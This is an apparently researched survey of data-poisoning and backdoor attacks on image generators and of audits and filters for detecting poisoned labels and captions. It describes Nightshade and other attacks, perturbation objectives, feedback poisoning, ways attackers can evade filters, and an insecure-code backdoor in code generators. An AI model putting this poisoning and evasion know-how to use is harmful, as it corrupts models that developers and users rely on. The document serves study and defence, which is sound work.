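An attacker would probably need more than 100 images to poison a concept in a large model trained from scratch. If the 2% figure held at that scale, a concept with 986,000 related pairs would need almost 20,000 poisoned images. That would still be 0.003% of a dataset of 600 million. An attacker could have bought a larger share of LAION-400M for $60, although few of those images would have had captions about any one concept.

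An attack on a model update takes less effort, and its effects can last. Shan and colleagues poisoned a Stable Diffusion 2 model with 500 images, then trained it on 200,000 clean image-caption pairs. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Random pairs repair the damage slowly because few of them concern the damaged concept. If a concept appears in 0.04% of captions, 200,000 pairs include about 80 that mention it. Training on clean pictures of that concept might repair it faster, but the developer would first have to know which concept was damaged.

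### Poison made for another model

In the results so far, the attacker had access to the feature extractor of the model under attack. Shan and colleagues also made poison images with each of their four generators and used 200 of them against the other three. Success rates ranged from 72% to 90%, compared with 87% to 96% when they attacked the same generator they had used to make the poison. Poison made with SDXL transferred best, with success rates of at least 85%.

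In these results, the poison worked better across models than Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues expected when they predicted that clean-label poison made for one model would have little effect on another. But the generators share some parts. Ding and colleagues note that SDXL's feature extractor has the same design as the one in earlier Stable Diffusion models, though SDXL's developers retrained it. The results therefore don't show how well the poison would work on a generator with a very different feature extractor.

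### Attacks on many concepts at once

Attacks on different concepts can coexist in one model. After Shan and colleagues poisoned a model to draw cats for "dog" and impressionism for "fantasy art", a prompt that mentioned both produced a cat in an impressionist style. But as the number of attacks grows, the model starts to fail on all concepts. Shan and colleagues tested this by poisoning randomly chosen concepts in SDXL with 100 images each and measuring overall scores on 20,000 ordinary prompts.

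| Model | Mean alignment score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean SDXL | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| A 2017 generator, AttnGAN | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, SDXL scored worse than a generator from 2017. Any developer who measured these scores would notice the damage. The attack also takes much more poison, since 100 images for each of 250 concepts make 25,000, or 20% of the training data when added to 100,000 clean pairs. LD-CC needed about 500 poisoned concepts for similar damage.

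Ding and colleagues, from the same research group, call this collapse "model implosion". In their experiments, images of "seashell" and "balloon" became unrecognisable, although the attack had not targeted these concepts or any related ones. The cross-attention maps for these words turned into scattered noise. Ding and colleagues describe 40 poisoned images per concept as weak poisoning, but across 500 concepts that came to 20,000 images, or 40% of their training set.

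One explanation for the collapse treats captions and images as two networks, each linking similar items. Training has to match the networks so that similar captions lead to similar images. A model can learn one exception, such as "bird" leading to a chandelier. Hundreds of unrelated exceptions make the training data inconsistent about which images belong near each other, so the model learns a distorted match that leads many captions to meaningless images.

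Ding and colleagues define a measure of this conflict, called alignment difficulty, and prove that it rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that a real model must collapse once the difficulty is high enough, and support this with experiments. Clean-label poison had to cover more concepts than dirty-label poison to do the same damage. They found no efficient way to repair a collapsed model and recommend reverting to a version from before the attack.

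An attacker who wants to go unnoticed therefore has a reason to target few concepts. That reason may weaken, because other researchers are looking for ways to avoid the collapse. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) proposes a method for planting backdoors for many concepts in one generator without damaging its ordinary images.

### Tests on newer generators

Later papers often cite Nightshade's results without retesting them. For example, *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the original experiments when it describes the spread to related concepts. No one seems to have published an independent replication with the same measure of success and the same amounts of clean data.

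The closest substitute is in *The Alignment Illusion*, which uses Nightshade as a baseline for a newer attack. Duan, Yao and their co-authors applied Nightshade while fine-tuning SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model with a different architecture. Their attacker wants a chosen feature to appear whenever a prompt contains a certain word, such as strawberries for "fruit". Three vision-language models judged by majority vote whether each image contained the feature.

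| Word in the prompt and added feature | SDXL, clean | SDXL, poisoned | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| fruit: strawberry | 9% | 91% | 6% | 94% |
| CEO: bald | 5% | 75% | 9% | 67% |
| accident: blood | 3% | 44% | 5% | 84% |
| cat: anime style | 4% | 50% | 0% | 52% |

The method still works on a 2024 generator. But a bowl of strawberries is still fruit, and making a model draw one kind of fruit more often may be easier than making it draw cats for "dog", so the success rates are not comparable with those of Shan and colleagues.

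Training methods have also changed since 2023. Machine-written captions are now common, but they don't remove the hidden features of a Nightshade image. Many developers also finish training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the generator towards images that people prefer. *The Alignment Illusion* surveyed 14 generators and found no reported use of this step before May 2025, but found it in every model with a public technical report since August 2025.

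This last step can weaken earlier poison. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump for "joker", then trained it with clean feedback on a variety of "joker" prompts, and the attack gradually lost its effect. The test made the poison easier to remove because all the feedback concerned the poisoned word. In ordinary training, a rare concept might receive almost no feedback.

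An attacker can also poison the feedback. The paper's main attack uses pairs of images in which the better-looking one carries hidden features of the attacker's choice, so people who compare the images honestly still teach the wrong preference. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the chosen feature appeared in up to 97% of images for the targeted word. On general prompts, the mean alignment score changed by less than 1% and FID improved slightly, but FID worsened by 18–21% on prompts with the targeted words.

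Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the newest generator in any of these tests, so they don't show how well Nightshade would work on the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

Some researchers also doubt that such attacks are practical. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can manipulate massive public datasets, and instead study poisoned add-ons that users share for image generators. Carlini and colleagues' prices for expired domains are evidence against this, at least for datasets that consist of links. Many people also have a motive to poison training data. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a way for artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission, and released it as a free application. It had 250,000 downloads in five days, though we can't tell from that how many altered images reached a training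 set, or whether enough of them targeted the same concept to have an effect.

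## How can the training examples under one label be audited?

An auditor can gather all the training examples under one label and look for ones that don't belong. If an attacker relabelled trucks as cars, for instance, the trucks will be among the examples labelled "car". An auditor who doesn't know which class was attacked has to check every label, and most classes are too large to inspect by eye. Researchers have therefore developed methods that rank the examples under each label or pick out a suspicious group.

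### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, proposed a way to find ordinary labelling mistakes. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities and has four steps:

1. Split the dataset into parts (they used four), train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the classes of the examples in the part left out. Repeat until every example has an out-of-sample prediction, meaning one from a model that did not train on it.
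2. Set a threshold for each class. For class j, this is the average probability of j among the n_j examples labelled j: t_j = (1/n_j) Σ p_j(x).
3. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. The likely true label is the most probable of these. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples in a table with a row for each given label and a column for each likely true label. Then scale each row to add up to the number of examples with that label.

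For example, suppose an image of a dog is labelled "fox", and the thresholds are 0.6 for fox and 0.8 for dog. If the model gives fox a probability of 0.1 and dog 0.9, only dog reaches its threshold, so the image counts as a dog labelled "fox".

Separate thresholds help with rare classes. A model trained on few truck recordings may give real trucks an average truck probability of only 0.4. A threshold of 0.4 lets the method count some recordings as trucks that a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss.

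### How one cell can expose an attack

The following table uses invented counts for a dataset about the size of Dahme's, with 9,600 vehicle recordings. An attacker has changed 48 truck labels to "car", and the other labeling errors are accidental.

| Given label | Likely car | Likely truck | Likely other | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 8,020 | **52** | 60 | 8,132 |
| Truck | 20 | 205 | 5 | 230 |
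| Other | 60 | 3 | 1,175 | 1,238 |
| Total | 8,100 | 260 | 1,240 | 9,600 |

An auditor should divide each cell by its column total, which is the size of the class that lost the examples. The 52 recordings labelled "car" that are likely trucks make up 20% of all likely trucks, while the errors in every other off-diagonal cell are less than 5% of their column. The attack is easy to miss in the total error rate, which rose from 1.6% to 2.1%, and in the "car" row, where only 0.6% of the recordings are likely trucks.

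Someone still has to look at the examples in a large cell, because its size doesn't prove an attack. For example, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet images of missiles were labeled "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles.

"Confident Learning: Estimating Uncertainty in Dataset Labels" proves that its method finds all labelling errors under certain conditions. Two of these are that the chance of a mistake depends only on an example's true class, and that "car" is a more likely label for a car than for a truck. An attacker can break the first condition by labelling as cars only the trucks that most resemble them, and the second by labelling every truck as a car. The proof also allows only limited error in the model's probabilities, which poisoned training data can distort. In tests on CIFAR-10, the method outperformed seven others for learning from noisy labels,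 but the researchers had flipped those labels at random.

### Activation clustering

Two methods from 2018 look for poison in a trained network's internal representations of the examples. Both target backdoor attacks, in which the poisoned examples contain a trigger.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for each training example. For each label, they reduce the activations to ten numbers per example and split the examples into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing.

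K-means always produces two clusters, even when a class has no poison, so the auditor needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without one cluster, then use it to classify that cluster. Let l be the number of examples that get their given label and p the number that get the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the cluster is probably poisoned.
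- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, with 70/30 the most uneven, while poisoned examples usually formed a smaller cluster.
- **Silhouette score.** For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b). A higher score means the clusters are further apart, which suggests poison.

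In the original experiments, with 10% poison in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clustering separated clean from poisoned examples with 99.97% accuracy. On traffic signs and film reviews, accuracy was 100%. Reclassification was the most reliable of the three tests, with scores of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

Chen and colleagues suggest that activation clustering works because a backdoored network can still distinguish the two classes involved. A stop sign with a sticker, labelled "speed limit", produces activations similar to those of other stop signs, and the network still has to recognise ordinary stop signs. Class-targeted poisoning is meant to destroy this ability. A network that has learned to treat trucks as cars may no longer represent them differently. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the digits 7, 8 and 9 shared a label, and the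 network's activations for them were much less distinct.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a network on the suspect data and examine one label at a time. If R(x_i) is the network's representation of example i and R̄ is the average over the label, the outlier score is

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².

Here v is the direction in which the representations vary most, which the auditor finds with a singular value decomposition. If the poisoned examples form a distinct group, much of the variation lies between that group and the clean examples, so v points roughly from one to the other. The auditor deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. The number deleted is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples expected.

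Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where μ is a group's average representation, σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the label, which must be below one half. Dahme's 48 trucks made up about 0.6% of the recordings labelled "car". For the guarantee to apply there, the averages would have to be about 32 standard deviations apart. The method can work with a smaller gap, but the guarantee is weakest when an attacker hides a few examples in a large class.

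In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class (250 or 500 images). When the attacker added 500, at most seven remained after the deletion. When the attacker added 250, few or none usually remained, but in one case 57 did. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets".

### When poison makes up much of the class

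*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) retested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor that relabels images from other classes. Its version of activation clustering treats the smaller cluster as suspicious only if it contains at most 35% of the class. The table gives spectral results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

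| Poison rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Clustering, poison recall | Spectral signatures, AUROC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9% | 92% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 33% | 96% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.55 |

At a 10% poison rate, clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The 35% limit probably explains this, since both clusters may have been too large to flag, but Tamang didn't check how the clusters had formed.

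Tamang doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but the formula for the score offers a likely reason. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, the class average lies a fraction ε of the way from the clean average to the poisoned one. At 9%, the poisoned group's average is ten times as far from the class average as the clean group's. At 33% it is twice as far, and at 50% the distances are equal. The score squares the distance, so it doesn't depend on which side of the class average an example is on, and at 50% it can't separate the groups.

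When more than half of a class is poisoned, the clean examples tend to get the higher suspicion scores, and an auditor who treats the minority as suspicious would delete them. Poisoned examples could easily become the majority when a developer updates an image generator. In Shan and colleagues' experiments with such updates, poisoned pairs probably outnumbered the new clean pairs for the same concept.

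### When the auditing model has learned the poison

Both 2018 methods use a network trained on the suspect labels. Confident learning has a similar weakness, because the model that predicts each quarter of the data has trained on the flipped labels in the other three. Dahme's poisoned network classified about 96% of unfamiliar truck recordings as cars. Predictions from a network like that would give little sign that a truck labelled "car" was mislabelled. Confident learning's threshold for the truck class would also fall, which might partly compensate.

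In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels. It flips 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, chosen so that the trained network misclassifies images with a trigger, even though no training image contains the trigger. In the version aimed at dogs, 1,416 of the flipped images were dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". Although the goal is a backdoor, an auditor faces much the same task as with class-targeted label flipping.

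One of their audits finds an image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar features, and measures the share that have a different label. They ran it with features from three networks:

- With features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, AUROC was 0.546, barely better than chance.
- With features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, it was 0.967.
- With features from a network of the first type trained on the correct labels, it was 0.995. A real auditor wouldn't have these labels, but the result shows that the poison caused the failure, and not the type of network.

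A second audit compares each image's features with the average features of every class. An image is suspicious if it is closer to another class's average than to its own class's. The table shows how many images each method had to delete to remove 90% of the flipped ones. The 2018 methods used features from the poisoned network, while the class-average method used features from DINOv2.

| Method | Truck attack: deleted | Of these, clean | Dog attack: deleted | Of these, clean |
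|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral signatures | 12,500 | 11,145 | never reached 90% | – |
| Activation clustering | 10,000 | 8,630 | 25,001 | 23,617 |
| Class averages | 1,419 | 69 | 3,432 | 2,082 |

Much of the waste comes from not knowing which class was poisoned, since the 2018 methods deleted the same share of every class.

Switching to DINOv2 features doesn't fix the older methods. Within the "cat" label, activation clustering's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.122 after the switch. The method uses the labels only to group the images, then searches for a cluster that forms only because the poisoned network has learned the backdoor. By contrast, an audit that compares each image with its label needs features from a model that has never trained on those labels.

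Clustering and spectral signatures appear to be a poor fit for detecting poison without a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both methods on such an attack. The poisoned examples paired ordinary task descriptions with insecure code, which replaced secure code that does the same job. Neither method could isolate these examples in any of three code generators.

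Dey and Islam also retrained the network after each audit. Deleting 2,728 images with the class-average audit reduced the dog attack's success rate from 95% to about 25%. Confident learning, with the same DINOv2 features and number of deletions, left it at 67%, even though its AUROC was slightly higher. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, but each audit deletes only the top-ranked ones, and confident learning ranked fewer of the flipped images that high.

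DINOv2 already recognises CIFAR-10's classes well, so the same audit may do worse on medical scans or other images unlike DINOv2's training data. Attackers can also adapt. When the attacker chose dog images to evade the class-average audit, that audit caught 1.4% of the flips, while the cruder neighbour audit caught 58.5%. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every method for detecting backdoors relies on assumptions about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows these assumptions can try to violate them.

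### Poison that fits in and honest examples that stand out

A neighbour audit can miss wrong labels that are plausible. Dey and Islam counted 265 dog images in CIFAR-10 whose nearest neighbours were at least half cats, and an attacker could label these "cat" without making them stand out. No truck image had that many deer among its nearest neighbours, and deleting suspicious images stopped the truck attack almost completely.

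Clean-label poison is even harder to find. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), researchers tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them clean-label poison, and ran the method only on the class they knew was poisoned. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images it flagged was poisoned.

Clean examples can also look suspicious if they are rare. A class such as "dog" includes unusual breeds, drawings and photos from odd angles, and a network may represent these as a separate group. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Tamang's version of activation clustering flagged no images in three of five runs, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 in the other two. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that many clean groups had higher silhouette scores than groups containing backdoored images.

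Confident learning doesn't count an unusual image as an error if none of its class probabilities reaches its threshold, which can happen when the image doesn't clearly resemble any class. Outlier methods may still flag the image, so reviewing flagged examples is safer than deleting them automatically, at least in small classes.

### Comparing annotators, suppliers and dates

If the dataset records who labelled each example, an auditor can break a suspicious cell down by source. Suppose four suppliers each labelled 65 of the 260 trucks in the table above. Three of them each labelled one truck "car", and the fourth labelled 49 that way. The fourth supplier got 75% of its trucks wrong and the others about 1.5%. If each supplier labelled 2,400 recordings in total, the fourth's overall error rate would be only 2 percentage points higher than the others'.

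The same comparison works for individual annotators, user accounts or upload dates. For example, a sudden rise in trucks labelled "car" during one week would point to whoever could write to the data then. But sources may differ for innocent reasons, such as one supplier having noisier recordings or different instructions about vans. To rule this out, the developer can give every supplier some of the same recordings and compare their labels.

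An attacker who controls accounts at all four suppliers can defeat the comparison. If the attacker flipped 12 labels at each, every supplier would label 13 of its 65 trucks "car", and none would stand out.

The developer can also leave out one source at a time, retrain the model and measure the effect. Chen and colleagues rule out a similar earlier defence, by Baracaldo and others, for backdoors in deep networks because it needs too much retraining and the developer has no test inputs with the trigger. The second objection doesn't apply to class-targeted poisoning, because ordinary trucks reveal the fault. With only four suppliers, the four extra training runs may be feasible for a small model.

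An auditor can also check labels without relying on a model or on differences between sources, by having a sample re-labelled blind. The auditor draws random examples labelled "car", mixes in examples from other classes, hides the labels and asks new annotators to label them all. Without the mixing, annotators could guess that most answers should be "car" and overlook the exceptions. The annotators should not come from a supplier under suspicion. At least two should label each example, so that the auditor can estimate how often honest annotators disagree.

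In the example above, a random sample of 100 recordings labelled "car" would contain no trucks about half the time. It makes sense to take extra samples from suspicious cells and sources, and keep the random sample to estimate the error rate for the whole class. Blind re-labelling can't detect clean-label poison, because a careful annotator would give those examples the same labels.

### From labels to captions

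To audit captioned data in the same way, an auditor first has to sort the captions by concept. A simple program can keep the nouns in each caption and make them singular, so that every image whose caption contains "dog" or "dogs" goes into the "dog" group. To include related words, the program can use a dictionary of synonyms or a text model such as CLIP, as Shan and colleagues did. These invented captions show some of the problems with this method.

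| Caption | What the image shows | In the "dog" group? |
|---|---|---|
| A dog asleep on a sofa | A dog and a sofa | Yes |
| Two puppies in the snow | Two dogs | Only with related words |
| Rex at the beach | A dog | No |
| Dog food, 5 kg bag | A paper bag | Yes |
| Hot dog with mustard | A sausage | Yes |

Adding related words recovers the puppies but makes the group larger and more varied. In LAION-Aesthetic, they make the "portrait" group about 19 times as large. A thousand poisoned images would be about 0.1% of the narrow group but only 0.005% of the wide one. The condition for spectral signatures would be harder to meet, because ε is smaller and the variation within the group is probably larger.

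A caption that names several things puts its image in several groups. The first image in the table belongs under both "dog" and "sofa", so it has no single true label, and confident learning's table can't be used without changes. The auditor can instead check, for each concept, whether the caption mentions it and whether the image shows it.

Captions leave out most of what an image shows, so it is normal for a picture of a dog to have a caption that doesn't mention one. A caption that mentions a dog when the image shows none is more suspicious, though it can be innocent, as when the image shows a bag of dog food. If many of these dogless images show the same wrong thing, such as cats, that is stronger evidence of an attack.

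The audit misses examples whose captions don't mention the label. The auditor can find pictures like the one of Rex by grouping images by appearance, with a model such as DINOv2, and then reading the captions in each group. But a cat captioned "dog" would be in the group of cats, where it may be one odd caption among hundreds of thousands. Filters that score how well each image matches its own caption don't need groups.

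## Can poisoned image-caption pairs be filtered out before training?

Developers who train on web data already discard image-caption pairs with low alignment scores, which they usually compute with CLIP or a similar model. This filter is meant for sloppy captions but can also remove dirty-label poison. Clean-label poison is harder to catch.

### Five defences against Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested five defences, including an alignment filter, against Nightshade, their own attack. They made 300 poisoned pairs for each attacked concept and assumed that the developer knew how Nightshade worked. The table leaves out one defence, which monitors concepts instead of pairs.

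| Defence | Poison | Poison recall | False positive rate | Drop in attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment filter | Dirty-label | 89% | 10% | not given |
| Alignment filter | Nightshade | 47% | 10% | under 4% |
| High-loss filter | Nightshade | 47% | 10% | under 5% |
| Gradient outliers | Nightshade | under 32% | 10% | not given |
| Recaptioning | Nightshade | – | – | under 6% |

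The alignment filter does much worse on Nightshade because the attack changes the features that a generator computes from an image but has little effect on those that an alignment model computes. Shan and colleagues think this is because the two feature extractors learn different tasks. An alignment model learns to match images with text and tends to focus on high-level features, while a generator's extractor learns to reconstruct images, so it may focus on finer detail. An altered picture of a dog, captioned "dog", therefore often gets a normal alignment score. An alignment model customised to respond to the same alterations as the generator might work better, but Shan and colleagues left that for future work.

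The high-loss filter runs a clean generator on every pair and removes the pairs with the highest loss. Poisoned pairs contradict what the clean generator has learned, so their loss should be high. But web data contains many odd images and vague captions, which also have a high loss. Removing 10% of the clean pairs could also harm the generator being trained, because unusual examples help it handle unusual requests.

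The gradient method computes how each pair would change the model's parameters and flags unusual changes with a one-class SVM, an algorithm that draws a boundary around typical examples. This method caught less than a third of the poison in a dataset that was 1% poisoned. Shan and colleagues don't explain why, but the variety of the clean pairs probably matters here too.

Concept-frequency monitoring looks for words that suddenly become more common in captions, as "dog" would if someone added hundreds of poisoned dog pairs. To see how much frequencies vary without an attack, Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion pairs. Across ten repetitions, an average of more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisoned pairs to LD-CC's training data changed the frequency by less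 than 30% for over 91% of the attacked concepts. An alarm set at 30% would go off for about a fifth of clean concepts and miss at least nine in ten attacks. False alarms would be even more common in practice, because captions also change with the news and with where the developer collects them.

### Why catching half the poison is not enough

A recall of 47% leaves 159 of the 300 poisoned pairs in the training set. In the earlier experiments, 100 Nightshade images were enough for an 85% success rate on SDXL, so the filter hardly weakens the attack. If an attack needs n poisoned pairs and the filter's recall is r, the attacker has to submit about

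n / (1 − r)

pairs. At a recall of 47%, that is 1.9 times as many as without the filter, and at 89% it is about nine times as many. A dirty-label attack that needs 750 pairs would then take about 6,800. This makes the alignment filter worth using, but the attacker can run CLIP too, and could submit only the mislabelled pairs that score well.

Shan and colleagues also report that the alignment filter has a precision of 91% on dirty-label poison and 63% on Nightshade. With a recall of 89% and a false positive rate of 10%, a precision of 91% implies that about half the test pairs were poisoned. With 300 poisoned pairs among 100,000 clean ones, the same filter would flag 267 poisoned pairs and 10,000 clean ones, so its precision would be less than 3%.

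### Recognising a known tool

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) builds its detector from Nightshade's output, whereas the defences above look for general signs of poison. In testing, the detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean images.

Anyone can run the free Nightshade application on clean images to obtain examples of its poison. Foerster and colleagues used such examples to model the perturbations, the small pixel changes that the tool adds. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed identifies altered images, learns the characteristics of the perturbations from public examples, and then removes them. An alignment model can miss the perturbations because they don't change what the image shows, but they apparently leave traces that a specialised detector can learn.

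This approach works less well against an attacker who keeps their tool private, because the developer then has no examples to learn from. Foerster and colleagues report that a single detector can recognise several perturbation techniques, including Glaze. That could help with close relatives of known tools, but a technique the detector has never encountered is harder to recognise. The 99.98% figure is therefore strong evidence that the detector catches copies of the public Nightshade tool, but only weak evidence that it would catch a new attack.

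LightShed also undermines Nightshade's intended use. Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would protect artists even if developers could detect it, because developers would leave the detected images out of training. But LightShed removes the perturbation, so a developer could train on the image anyway. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-to-image models, which produce a modified version of an input image, can also defeat protective perturbations. This approach doesn't require examples from the attacker's tool, but a developer without a detector would have to process every image that might be poisoned.

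### Replacing the captions

Recaptioning corrects ordinary dirty-label poison, but when Shan and colleagues tried it on Nightshade with the captioning model BLIP, the attack worked almost as well as before. BLIP's captions for the altered dog images often still mentioned dogs or something related. If BLIP had detected the hidden cat features and written "cat", the pair would have been harmless, because the generator would have learned to connect cat features with the word "cat".

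Recaptioning also exposes the developer to the attack by Wu and colleagues on the captioning model itself. To get a statue captioned as a cat, the attacker takes a picture of a statue, x, and a picture of a cat, x_cat, and looks for a small perturbation δ that minimises

distance(φ(x + δ), φ(x_cat)),

where φ is the captioning model's image feature extractor. The default limit on δ is 16/255 per pixel, or about 6% of the range from black to white.

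Wu and colleagues tested three public captioning models on 25 pairs of concepts. They counted a caption as a success only if it mentioned the cat, didn't mention the statue, and matched the cat picture better than the statue picture. The success rate was 71–73% for images from LAION-Aesthetic and 89–93% for a collection of more detailed photographs. They suggest LAION's images are harder to alter because many show a single object on an empty background, which leaves less room to hide a perturbation. Asking the captioning model for longer or more literal captions made almost no difference.

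They then fine-tuned three generators on 12,500 pairs, including 125 successfully mislabelled pairs for each of the 25 attacked concepts. The table compares how often the generators failed to draw the requested concept after training on this poison and after training on ordinary dirty-label poison.

| Generator | Mislabelled by the captioning model | Ordinary dirty-label poison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
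| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX (2024) | 99% | 100% |

A quarter of the training data was poisoned, far more than an attacker could expect to poison in a large dataset. But the attack also worked 97% of the time when Wu and colleagues poisoned only 2.5% of the data. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, including 500 poisoned pairs for each concept.

An alignment filter could still catch these pairs after captioning. When Wu and colleagues compared the false captions with the unaltered images, the similarity scores were only 4–6% of those for the correct captions. An alignment model that the perturbation does not fool should therefore give the pair a low score. The attacker could respond by finding a perturbation that fools both models. That seems plausible, because Wu and colleagues also fooled commercial captioning models from Google and Microsoft more than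 73% of the time, without access to the models' internals.

Simple changes to the images before captioning disrupted most of the perturbations, but an attacker can design perturbations that survive them. DiffPure, a stronger method that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations, can stop the attack but leads to worse captions, and this would affect every clean image as well.

### Poison that shows only across many images

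Some poisoned pairs look normal when checked one at a time. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) added company logos to ordinary training images, such as pictures of backpacks, without changing the captions. A model trained on these images adds the logo to images it generates, even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The attack works because a generator learns visual patterns that recur in its training data. In a preliminary experiment, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on images of the same toy in different places and styles, with captions that didn't mention it. The model then drew the toy for unrelated prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene".

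An attacker can hide a logo in an image using a generator that has learned to draw it. The attacker first edits the image slightly several times to find where the logo appears naturally, then redraws only that area, matching the logo to the style of the picture. The caption still describes the image, and logos on objects such as backpacks are common, so an alignment filter or a person checking a single pair is unlikely to reject it. Only repetition reveals the attack, when the same unfamiliar logo appears on backpacks, mugs and shop signs in images from supposedly unrelated sources.

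Jang and colleagues can find the logo automatically by comparing image regions with a reference picture of it. A developer who doesn't know which logo to look for would need to search for any small pattern that recurs across the dataset.

The Silent Branding attack isn't class-targeted, because the logo can appear for any prompt. But an attacker could presumably use the same approach on one concept, for example by adding a logo only to pictures of dogs.

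### Comparing each pair with its neighbours

A filter can check an image-caption pair against similar pairs in the dataset. If a picture of a cat is captioned "dog", the most similar images (its neighbours) are probably other cats with captions that mention cats, so the word "dog" stands out. LEMoN, a 2025 method for detecting mismatched captions, uses neighbours of both the image and the text. A neighbour check compares images with images and captions with captions, so it can detect a mismatch that a direct comparison of image and caption misses. The attacker could respond by adding near-copies of the poisoned pair, which would become one another's neighbours and make the false caption look normal.

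Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, combine neighbour checks with a search for repeated phrases. They start from the observation that a small set of poisoned pairs can change a model only if the effects of those pairs add up. In one linear layer of a network, training pair i changes the weights in proportion to g_i = d_i h_iᵀ, where h_i is the layer's input and d_i is the gradient of the loss at its output. The similarity between the changes from two pairs is

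g_i · g_j = (h_i · h_j)(d_i · d_j).

Two training pairs reinforce each other when their inputs are similar and they push the model's output in the same direction. Poisoned pairs with the same goal should push it in the same direction. The developer can't compute the pairs' gradients before training, but can look for similarities between pairs in the dataset. An attacker who removes these similarities risks weakening the attack. The similarities therefore suggest where to look for poison, but it may not be visible there.

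### TraceGuard's six features

TraceGuard uses CLIP to represent each image as x_i and its text as y_i, both scaled to length 1, so that a dot product measures similarity. It then finds the k = 10 most similar images and the 10 most similar texts for each pair, and computes six features:

- Image-to-text support: A_i = (1/k) Σ y_i · y_j, summed over the pairs j with the most similar images. A low value means that similar images have different captions.
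- Text-to-image support: B_i = (1/k) Σ x_i · x_j, summed over the pairs with the most similar texts. A low value means that similar captions come with different images.
- Neighbour disagreement: ‖(P_x P_y)_i − (P_y P_x)_i‖. Row i of the matrix P_x divides a weight of 1 among the pair's image neighbours, and P_y does the same for its text neighbours. The formula compares moving to an image neighbour and then a text neighbour with doing so in the reverse order. The two routes lead to different places if the image and text belong to different groups.
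- Image-text support gap: max(a_i − A_i, b_i − B_i), where a_i is the image's average similarity to its image neighbours and b_i is the text's average similarity to its text neighbours. A high value means that the pair fits in well on one side but not on the other.
- Text-span frequency: the share of the dataset that contains a given phrase from the text, using the pair's most common phrase.
- Text-span erasure gain: the largest increase in A_i from deleting one phrase. If a picture of a cat has the caption "a dog on a sofa", deleting "dog" may bring the caption closer to those of similar images.

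Clean pairs can also have extreme values. Captions repeat ordinary phrases such as "a photo of", and an image of a bag of dog food may have a caption similar to those for images of real dogs. Li and colleagues therefore look for pairs that stand out in several ways.

### From six features to a list of pairs to remove

TraceGuard converts each feature to a percentile, with more suspicious values ranked higher, and builds five rankings:

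1. the geometric mean of the two support percentiles
2. the higher of the erasure-gain and frequency percentiles
3. the higher of the erasure-gain and support-gap percentiles
4. neighbour disagreement alone
5. the highest of all six percentiles

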